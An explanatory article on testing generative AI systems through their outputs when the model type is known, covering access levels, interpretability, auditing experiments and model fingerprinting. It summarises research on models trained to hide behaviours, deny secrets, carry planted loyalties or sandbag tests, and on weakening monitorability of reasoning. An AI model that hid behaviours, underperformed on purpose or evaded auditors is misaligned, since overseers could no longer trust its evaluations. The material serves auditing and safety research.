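# Black-box testing of generative AI systems whose model type is known: attack strategy and its limits

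## What is being tested and what the tester knows

In black-box testing of a generative AI system, the tester looks for failures by sending inputs and examining the outputs, without looking inside the model. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content, and chatbots are the most familiar example.

Black-box testers often know what kind of model a system runs on, sometimes because the operator has told a journalist. Lung (2025), in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*, reported that Airbnb's customer service agent ran on 13 models. Brian Chesky, the company's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Airbnb was relying "a lot" on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By May 2026 the agent could handle 70% of customer service tickets, according to Lung, in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of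 Chinese open-source AI models*, and two committees of the US House of Representatives were asking Airbnb about its Chinese models. A tester can use this information but still doesn't know which of the models will answer a given question, which version of Qwen Airbnb installed, whether Airbnb trained it further, or what instructions and filters surround it.

### How a model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the input into tokens, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut to four words to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The model first gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A formula called softmax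 then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. For "all", that gives 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44. The probabilities for "the", "your" and "that" are 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. In the example, it draws "all" 44% of the time. About one time in twelve it draws "that", and the rest of the text then continues from "that" instead of "all".

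The operator can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature. The program divides the scores by this number before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. An outside tester usually sees only the output words, not these probabilities, and the same input may produce different words the next time.

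The model's architecture (the layout of the computation) and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) determine the probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, then on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses in which one has been marked as better, usually by people. The last stage is meant to make the model helpful and less harmful, and many of the refusals that a tester encounters result from it. Anyone who has the finished weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the architecture.

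### What surrounds the model

The model is only one part of the system a customer uses. The operator also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is placed before the customer's message and that the customer normally doesn't see. It can be one sentence or much longer, and Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) explains that the system joins these instructions and the customer's message into one string before the model processes them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes many weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Anyone whose text ends up in the string, including the customer, can therefore write text that works as an instruction.

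Many systems add retrieval, which can put text written by third parties into the model's input. A search program finds passages relevant to the question, in the operator's documents or on the web, and adds them to the input. Systems with tools also act on the model's output, for example by querying a database or changing a booking. There may also be filters on both input and output. An input filter blocks suspicious messages before they reach the model, and an output filter withholds a finished response. Either filter may itself be a language model.

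A test targets the whole system, including the model and the software around it, because that is what an attacker meets. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether it lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. So a developer's careful testing of the model doesn't establish whether a product built on it is safe. A weakness in the model also doesn't necessarily make the product insecure, because, as the paper notes, good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, therefore advises testers to send their inputs through the system's own interface rather than straight to the model, with the same filters, tools and settings that customers get.

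### Red teaming and the three levels

People in the field call this work red teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American military simulations of the Cold War, in which the enemy team was red and the home team blue. Security specialists borrowed it for staged break-ins into buildings and networks, then AI developers borrowed it from them, and its meaning narrowed along the way. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to red-team eight language models by typing prompts to try to make them misbehave. CSET objected that this leaves out much of what attackers do, such as stealing the model. NIST defines red teaming more broadly as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The methods of black-box testing resemble those used at DEF CON, since the tester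 has mostly prompts to work with.

The Japan AI Safety Institute classifies red teaming by what the testers know before they start. In a black-box test they have no prior knowledge of the system, such as its internal structure. In a white-box test they have sufficient knowledge of it, and in a grey-box test they have partial knowledge. NIST describes a range of grey-box attacks. In one example, the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights, and in another, the attacker knows both and lacks only the training data. A tester who knows the model type falls within this range, usually towards the black-box end.

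Other papers use the same terms for what a tester can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access from model information, which is what the developer tells the evaluator about the system. It defines grey-box access as a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities, or permission to fine-tune the model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, grey-box access means having the logs, system prompts and document stores but not the weights, as a company that deploys somebody else's model usually does. So that company and an outsider who has only learned the model's name can both count as grey-box testers, although they have almost entirely different information about the system.

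A tester who knows that a chatbot runs on Qwen but can only type into its chat window is running a grey-box test by the Japan AI Safety Institute's definition, and has black-box access by the definition of Charnock and colleagues. Both labels are right. Knowing the model helps the tester decide where to look, but they can only choose inputs and see outputs, so they are limited to black-box methods. White-box access would also give them the model's weights, internal activity and gradients, which measure how a small change at one point would shift the result.

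*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access levels as cumulative, so grey-box access includes everything that black-box access offers, and white-box access includes both. Outside assessors of the most advanced systems often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more. A single test can also mix levels, because the parts of a target have different owners. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to go through the components one by one, since a commercial model basically allows only black-box testing, while the operator can give testers full access to its own retrieval code.

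### Five things a tester may know

"We know which model it is" can mean at least five things, and each leaves something different in the dark.

The architecture is the least informative part of what the tester knows. Jurafsky and Martin list GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral, from four companies, under one broad design, the decoder, which computes each token from the tokens before it. A tester who knows that the target is a decoder knows how it generates text but not what it learned, and so cannot tell from the architecture which requests it will answer or refuse.

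Knowing the model's family and version narrows the possibilities much more. A family is a line of models from one developer, usually in several sizes and generations, and the version picks out one of them. How much this helps the tester depends heavily on whether the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its weights. If it is, the tester can download and study the original, but otherwise the tester has only a name and some documentation. In either case, the tester can't tell from the name what the operator has done to the model since.

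With the weights, the tester can compute how probable any response to any input is for the model alone. The weights don't come with the training data, and they contain nothing about the system prompt or the filters. No one can tell which inputs will cause a failure just by inspecting billions of numbers. If someone has fine-tuned the base model to make the target, the target's weights differ from the published ones.

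An outsider often knows that a model was later fine-tuned, but not what data was used, how much the model changed or in which direction. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and NIST lists deliberate fine-tuning against refusals among the attacks on generative models. NIST also reports attacks in which backdoors, hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, survived fine-tuning by downstream users. A tester therefore can't assume that the target inherits all or none of its base model's faults. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for customised red teaming wherever fine-tuning is involved.

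Testers may also have only partial knowledge of the surrounding system. An operator might disclose the system prompt but not the sampling settings, or say that there is a filter but not the threshold at which it blocks. Each piece helps the tester interpret results. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who has the system prompt may be able to tell whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the ability or because of its instructions. They count the system prompt as part of the minimum information that an evaluator of an advanced model should get. Someone testing a company's chatbot through the public website often has less than that. Even with a full description of the surrounding system, a tester still does not know how the model itself behaves.

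### An invented case: the shop's support assistant

An online shop has a support chat assistant on its website. The shop has said publicly that the assistant runs on a fine-tuned open-weight model and has named the model's family and version. The assistant searches the shop's help pages and can check order status. It has hidden instructions, and an output filter checks its responses before customers see them. The tester has the same access as any customer.

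| Kind of knowledge | What the tester has | What the tester lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The published description of the base model | Little that matters here |
| Family and version | The shop's statement | Proof that the statement is true and still current |
| Weights | The published weights of the base model | The weights that the shop runs |
| Later fine-tuning | The fact that it took place | The data, the amount and the effect on refusals |
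| Surrounding system | The existence of instructions, lookups and a filter | The wording of the instructions, what the filter blocks, the temperature |

A tester might try to get the assistant to promise a refund that the shop's policy rules out, and receive a short apology instead. (OWASP gives a similar example of a car dealership's chatbot that quotes prices, which raises the question of whether a quote binds the dealer.) The tester may not be able to tell from the chat window what produced the apology. It may have come from the base model's training, the fine-tuning, or a line in the hidden instructions. Or the model may have promised the refund, and the filter replaced the promise with a stock apology. In that case the model failed but the filter blocked the promise, and a slightly different wording might get past the filter another time.

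The shop could hand over the model's weights and instructions, so the tester first decides whether to ask for them or work only through the chat window. Next, the tester checks that the chat window runs the model the shop named. Knowing the model then helps the tester choose where to search for failures within a query budget, which is the number of inputs the tester may send. Because responses vary, the tester must also decide how often to repeat each attempt, and who or what will judge whether a response counts as a failure. Finally, the tester decides what to tell the shop, which is hardest when the search has found no failures.

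## Choosing between testing outputs and opening the model

According to a familiar argument, having the weights of the shop's AI assistant wouldn't help its tester much. Nobody can read a neural network, so a tester with the weights would still have to give the model inputs and look at the outputs, just as a tester without them would.

### Why nobody can read off what a model will do

The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, what each layer multiplies and adds, and the order of these operations. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications. With different weights, the same architecture can translate, help with coding or produce gibberish. In a sense the file of weights holds every response the shop's assistant could give, but no entry in it is a written rule such as "don't promise refunds after 30 days".

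A programmer who built the refund desk by hand would write that rule as a line of code comparing the order date with today's date, and a reviewer could see from reading the line that it applies to every order. Sinha and colleagues draw this contrast between models and source code, which programmers design for people to read. They add that some ordinary software is also a black box, such as closed online services and binaries. A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, and it is about as readable as a list of weights. But somebody usually still has the source code, and specialists who don't can often reconstruct something readable, because a person once wrote the logic down. A model has no readable original to recover, so even its developer, who has the training code and data that explain how the weights came about, has to run the model to find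 out whether it promises refunds.

A tester cannot run the model on every possible input. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt can hold any of 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of 20 tokens. A tester who had sent a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have sent about 4 × 10²⁶.

Nearly all of those prompts are nonsense, so the figure overstates the problem. But even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts remain, and testing them at a thousand a second would take about three billion years. Twenty tokens is also only about a sentence, and real customers write more than that over several turns. Because responses vary, each prompt would also need more than one run.

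### Why mathematical proof does not fill the gap

For some software, programmers can avoid endless testing by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every permitted input, which is called formal verification. A neural network is a mathematical function, so the same approach is possible in principle.

Size is the obvious obstacle to proving how a network behaves. In a simple kind of network, each unit either passes a number on or outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to reason about. But each additional unit doubles the number of on-off patterns, so 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, which makes proofs feasible for small networks, or for small changes to a single input. A large language model has far more units, and some of its steps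 multiply parts of the input by one another, which can't be split into linear pieces.

Better provers and faster computers may raise that limit, but an engineer would still have to specify what to prove. For an image classifier, the engineer can specify numerically that the label must stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a certain amount. The shop's assistant must never promise a refund that the policy rules out, but there is no formula for which strings of words count as a promise. The engineer could have a second model decide, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as that model's decisions.

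Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every forbidden sentence has some probability too. Unless the operator cuts off the improbable tokens, the most anyone could prove about the model itself is that a forbidden response is very rare, not that it never happens. The proof would also hold only for the exact weights it covered, so it would no longer apply after the next round of fine-tuning.

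Proof is more useful for the code around the model. If the shop's software requires a staff member's approval for every refund, a programmer can verify that rule with ordinary software checks, regardless of what the assistant has promised a customer.

### What researchers can read inside a model in late 2026

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its most ambitious form would defeat the opacity argument by breaking a network into parts that people can understand and showing how those parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team worked mainly towards that goal for years. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

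Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make progress on directly. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example of why. When Anthropic studied whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, a simple method called steering worked better than more complex ones. Steering means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

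So two of the best-known groups in the field no longer put a complete account of a model first. They have a set of partial instruments instead, some of which have become quite good. One is the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of words, roughly the concepts the model is representing at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* a version that more reliably brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They published the code and ready-made lenses, though the team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

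Another tool describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both improve through training, because a description that leaves out something important gives a poor reconstruction. The trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

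The team used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A tester working from outputs could have reported the Russian responses but would have struggled to find the cause.

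The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the themes are usually right even where the details are wrong, so they look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means. This is good enough for finding leads, but it doesn't provide anything close to the readable list of behaviours that is missing according to the opacity argument.

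Lindsey also sees this as urgent because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading their responses and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who receive a bad response can still see it, but it is harder to work out from the text what led to it, or what the model might do in a situation nobody has tried.

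### Opaque is not the same as closed

Nobody can assess a model without running it, as the opacity argument holds, but this doesn't limit testers to examining outputs. A model is opaque if people can't understand its internals, and closed if they can't access them. Testers with access can make good use of internals that nobody understands.

Gradient search is the clearest example of how access to the weights helps a tester who doesn't know what they mean. The tester picks a response that the model should not give, computes its probability after a certain prompt, and uses gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would raise that probability. A program makes one of the promising changes, computes the probability again and repeats the process. A tester who sees only outputs learns much less from each attempt, often getting just another refusal that doesn't show whether the last change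 helped.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each level of access allows. With queries alone, a tester can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, try attacks that worked on other models, and search for new ones without gradients. With token probabilities, the tester can guide that search better. Full access to the model adds gradient search, direct changes to the activations, interpretability tools and fine-tuning. A little fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. For an open-weight model, this is also a realistic threat, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them.

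"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" classes access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results separately, as outside-the-box access. A tester can have all of a model's weights and none of this material, or the reverse. The paper also describes an arrangement in which testers can run whatever they like on the model but can't copy it. This gives a company that wants to protect its weights an option between handing them over and refusing.

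Testers are usually limited to outputs because the operator chooses to keep the rest of the system private. The shop's tester has more access than most because the base model's weights are public. The tester can do all of the above on the base model as a surrogate, or stand-in, although the shop's fine-tuned version may behave differently.

### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Much of the writing on this question concerns audits, which are structured assessments of a system against set criteria, often by outsiders. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and their paper is the fullest case against it.

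Generative AI systems accept too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers rely on hunches about which inputs matter, and the results depend on those hunches. Testers can easily miss failures triggered by inputs unlike ordinary test questions, such as a backdoor that only an odd phrase sets off. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test questions can make things worse by correcting the responses to those questions without fixing the flaw that caused them.

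Black-box testers also can't test the system's components separately. If they can't query the model without its filters, they may attribute a refusal to the model when a filter caused it, as could happen with the shop assistant's apology. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should get more access where the stakes call for more scrutiny, and that they should always state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the result.

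Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least black-box access, mainly because of the evidence it provides. If an auditor sends a question and gets a discriminatory answer, the system indisputably produced that answer. Skewed training data is weaker evidence, because the finished system may not have picked up the skew. A black-box audit also doesn't expose the company's trade secrets, costs less than the alternatives, and still works after the company changes the underlying model, so a regulator can use the same test on different products. Auditors can run it before release, on situations that haven't come up yet.

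Cen and Alur don't claim that this is always enough. Auditors can't tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a court may want to know both. Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much more access to request by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and decides what evidence would overturn it and what rate of wrong verdicts is tolerable. The auditor then requests the access needed to get that evidence. They think auditors often won't need access to the whole training pipeline.

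The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since "necessary" and "insufficient" can both be true. They differ mainly on how useful internal access is. Cen and Alur consider an auditor who must prove a particular charge, and for that purpose a recorded response is about as strong as evidence gets. Casper and colleagues worry about flaws nobody has thought of, which an auditor wouldn't know to ask about. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether internal access helps find such flaws.

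### What auditors found when researchers planted the answer

In each experiment, researchers fine-tune a model to have a flaw or secret that they know about. They then give different tools to different auditors, who may be people or other AI models, and see which auditors find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice used in biology.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third answered as if the user were a man or a woman, depending on the version. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret.

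The most effective techniques relied only on the model's outputs. In one, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's response and the model continues from there. In another, the model writes the user's side of the conversation. These techniques had success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but almost nothing worked on the secret word. White-box tools generally improved on the plain transcript, but by less than the output-only techniques did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations.

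In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each one by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

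The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups. The table gives some of the averages.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
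|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a response the agent had begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Those three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

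The three best set-ups used no internal access, and most of their advantage came from the helper. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it often did not. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, it never used the tool.

The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse than plain chat. Honesty steering was harmful overall, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

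White-box tools helped find some planted behaviours but not others. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, plain chat found it in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists active concepts inside the model raised that to 8, and an activation oracle, which Anthropic describes as answering ordinary questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Two output-only tools reached 15. Another planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find it. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked there.

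The "black-box" agent had more access than a customer has in the shop's chat window. A customer can't start the assistant's response, have the model write the user's side, send it raw text without the chat format or set the system prompt. The shop's tester has less access than the agent had in even the weakest set-up, so the result doesn't show that this tester can do without the weights. The 58% also depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, where it passed 80%. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then more firmly against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

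*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave human auditors a harder task. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which matters when the test is meant to reveal dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed under certain conditions, and the team gave the three harmless ones odd habits that might look suspicious. The other team had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the activations, without training the models.

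The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, mostly because they relied on transcripts and prompting. Activation measurements had correctly flagged one sandbagger but had also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two out of five right, which was still worse than guessing.

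The second stage is more encouraging than its score, because training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That hardly matters to a tester who wants to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability either way. One team and five models are too few to give reliable rates, and a model whose underperformance arose by accident might be easier or harder to catch.

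The evidence favours opening the model when the goal is to trace causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given written descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents without them. They could do this without seeing the training data, which earlier methods had needed.

Planted flaws are convenient because the researchers know the right answer, but the planting affects the result, which makes it harder to judge how much weight these findings should carry. Cywiński and colleagues note that in an earlier draft they trained two kinds of model without unrelated conversations. This made the secrets stand out in the activations, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good on the secret-word model.

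*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some models from earlier experiments had lost much of their ordinary ability during training. One group answered only "yes" or "no", even when asked for reasons, which puts an output-only auditor at an artificial disadvantage. The researchers also trained their own models to show a bias about a patient's race, gender or age in medical questions, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools they tried helped with the race bias, but steering made the audit worse for the age bias. Output-only audits did well where the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias and badly where it didn't, with a correlation of 0.79.

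These experiments suggest that extra access helps with some questions much more than others, and that a tool may do harm if the auditor can't use it well. They don't show that white-box tools are generally better than black-box tools, or the reverse.

### When to ask for more access, and for what

The tester should first write down the claim that the report will have to support, much as Cen and Alur advise, and then ask whether any set of outputs could support it. If so, the tester should work from outputs and spend the money on more queries. If not, the tester should ask for the one item that would show whether the claim holds, which is often much less than the weights.

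| What the tester has to establish | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| That the system can fail in a certain way | The customer's interface and enough queries |
| Which part of the system produced a response | The hidden instructions, the filter's logs, and a way to query the model without the filter |
| Whether the model has a tendency that ordinary chat doesn't bring out | An interface that lets the tester begin the model's response or send raw text |
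| Whether the model has an ability that it doesn't display | Permission to fine-tune a copy on a few correct answers |
| Whether someone has trained in a hidden behaviour | The fine-tuning data |
| Why a known failure happens | The weights or activations, and someone with experience of the tools |

If the shop's assistant promises a refund in one chat, that proves it can make such a promise, and testers don't need the weights to show it. No number of chats can prove that the assistant will never promise such a refund to anyone. Access to the weights can't prove this either, but it lets testers run a gradient search, which is a stronger attack than searching by hand and therefore gives better evidence when it fails.

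The request for training data is easy to overlook. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that output-only audits missed a loyalty planted in a model unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, while a check of the training data flagged it. The shop fine-tuned its model or paid someone to, so it probably has the data and can share it more easily than a large developer could.

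The choice also depends on the tester's time and experience. In AuditBench, some extra tools lowered the agent's success, and the human auditors in the sandbagging game had measurements they couldn't interpret with confidence. A tester with two days and no experience of interpretability would do better with the filter's logs and a second chat window that bypasses the filter than with access to the model's internals. With those, the tester could tell within minutes whether the short apology came from the model or the filter. If the shop refuses to provide them, the test can still go ahead through the public website, and the report should state what the tester asked for and didn't get.

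## Checking which model is behind the interface

The shop has said which open-weight model its assistant runs on, but a tester should check this before planning around it, because even an honest statement can be wrong. The hosting company may have switched to a newer version without telling anyone. It may have compressed the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run, or it may send some requests to a smaller model at busy times. The shop may also have fine-tuned the model again since then.

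Some sellers misstate which model they serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It identified 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had relied on, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. An endpoint is an address where a program can reach one named model. At 11 of the 24, the responses looked more like those of a different model. Two services sold access to GPT-5 but returned responses that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A shop that runs its own assistant has less to gain from such a swap, so its tester shouldn't assume a similar rate of mismatches.

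### Asking the system what it is

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, but few models can answer reliably. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a small subset of models could name themselves or their maker, and those usually gave just the family. Only one tested model gave its exact version. Others gave wrong answers, with openchat_3.5 identifying itself as ChatGPT and Qwen2-7B-Instruct naming DeepMind as its maker. Such errors usually occur because developers have trained a model on text that another company's model generated.

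The operator can also tell the model how to identify itself. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a system prompt saying they were Llama, from Meta. This generally worked, although some responses named the real developer. Models answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. The shop has probably told its assistant to introduce itself under the shop's own brand, so whatever it says would be weak evidence of which model it runs on.

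### Fingerprinting with chosen questions

Even a false answer helps to identify a model if that model gives it regularly. Pasquini and colleagues used this fact in LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its responses to eight questions. They started with about 50 candidate questions and looked for a combination that draws different responses from different models, but similar responses from the same model under different instructions and settings. Questions about the model's maker work well, and so do harmful requests, because different models word their refusals differently.

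The tool converts each question and its response into one list of numbers that represents their meaning. A small neural network then combines the eight lists and picks one of 42 model versions. To train the network, the researchers ran each model under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. They tested it on combinations built from parts not used in training. It picked the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with the first three. When the researchers added a model to the list after training, accuracy on that model averaged 81%.

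Fine-tuned models are harder to identify. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version of it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a rerun in which LLMmap had to trace 22 suspect models back to their parent models. It ranked the right parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. The shop's tester faces this same task, so the 95% figure is far too optimistic for the shop's assistant.

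The shop's output filter could unintentionally make fingerprinting less accurate. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who replaces every response that names a vendor or contains a typical refusal, and accuracy fell by more than half. A filter that replaces refusals with a stock apology would have a similar effect. The tester can avoid this problem by asking other kinds of questions, which performed about as well as the original eight.

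A correct match doesn't guarantee normal behaviour either. LLMmap matched all three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints to the right model. But Zhang and colleagues found that these endpoints answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% at Google's own endpoint. Under one type of attack, the resellers' responses averaged about 0.67 on a harmfulness score, compared with 0.90 for Google's. The cause is unknown. A tester who trusted the fingerprint would have reported that Gemini was much safer than it was.

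### Comparing a sample of outputs with a reference

Another approach is to skip the name and ask whether two endpoints respond alike. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, the kind of statistics a factory might use to compare two batches of screws. The tester needs a reference that certainly runs the claimed model, such as the published weights on a rented computer. The test then has four steps:

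1. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems, several times each and with the same settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue, with an average of ten responses per fragment.
2. A program lines up pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. It averages this agreement within the reference sample, within the suspect sample and between the two. The distance is the sum of the two "within" averages minus twice the "between" average.
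4. It shuffles all the responses into two random piles, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. If very few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the two systems probably differ.

Suppose pairs of reference responses match at 30% of positions on average, pairs of suspect responses at 32%, and mixed pairs at 25%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. If both systems ran the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

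In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them deviated from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test also detected fine-tuning in a small Llama model more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

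Cai and colleagues found the test less reliable. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time. They also simulated a provider that used a compressed copy for only a fifth of its responses, and the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. The test can also wrongly flag honest providers, because they run the same weights on different software, which shifts the outputs slightly.

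Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made the comparison simpler and cheaper. They use five questions that each ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Even when asked to choose at random, models strongly favour some options, and these differ from model to model. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares the tallies with 1,000 stored reference responses per question. Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, substituting each one for every other. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit. Those figures are for complete substitution, and a reseller that recognises the questions could send just those to the genuine model.

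The shop's tester has no suitable reference for either test. Because the shop fine-tuned its copy, the tester would learn nothing new from a result of "different". The tester can still use these methods to compare the assistant with itself on different days.

### What token probabilities reveal

Some interfaces return the probability of each token along with the text. A tester with a reference copy of the model can run the same input through it and compare the probabilities. This gives stronger evidence than comparing the text, because a small change in the weights shifts the probabilities even when the words stay the same. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software check they studied, sensitive enough to reveal compression or a minor version change. However, the probabilities also vary a little with hardware and serving software.

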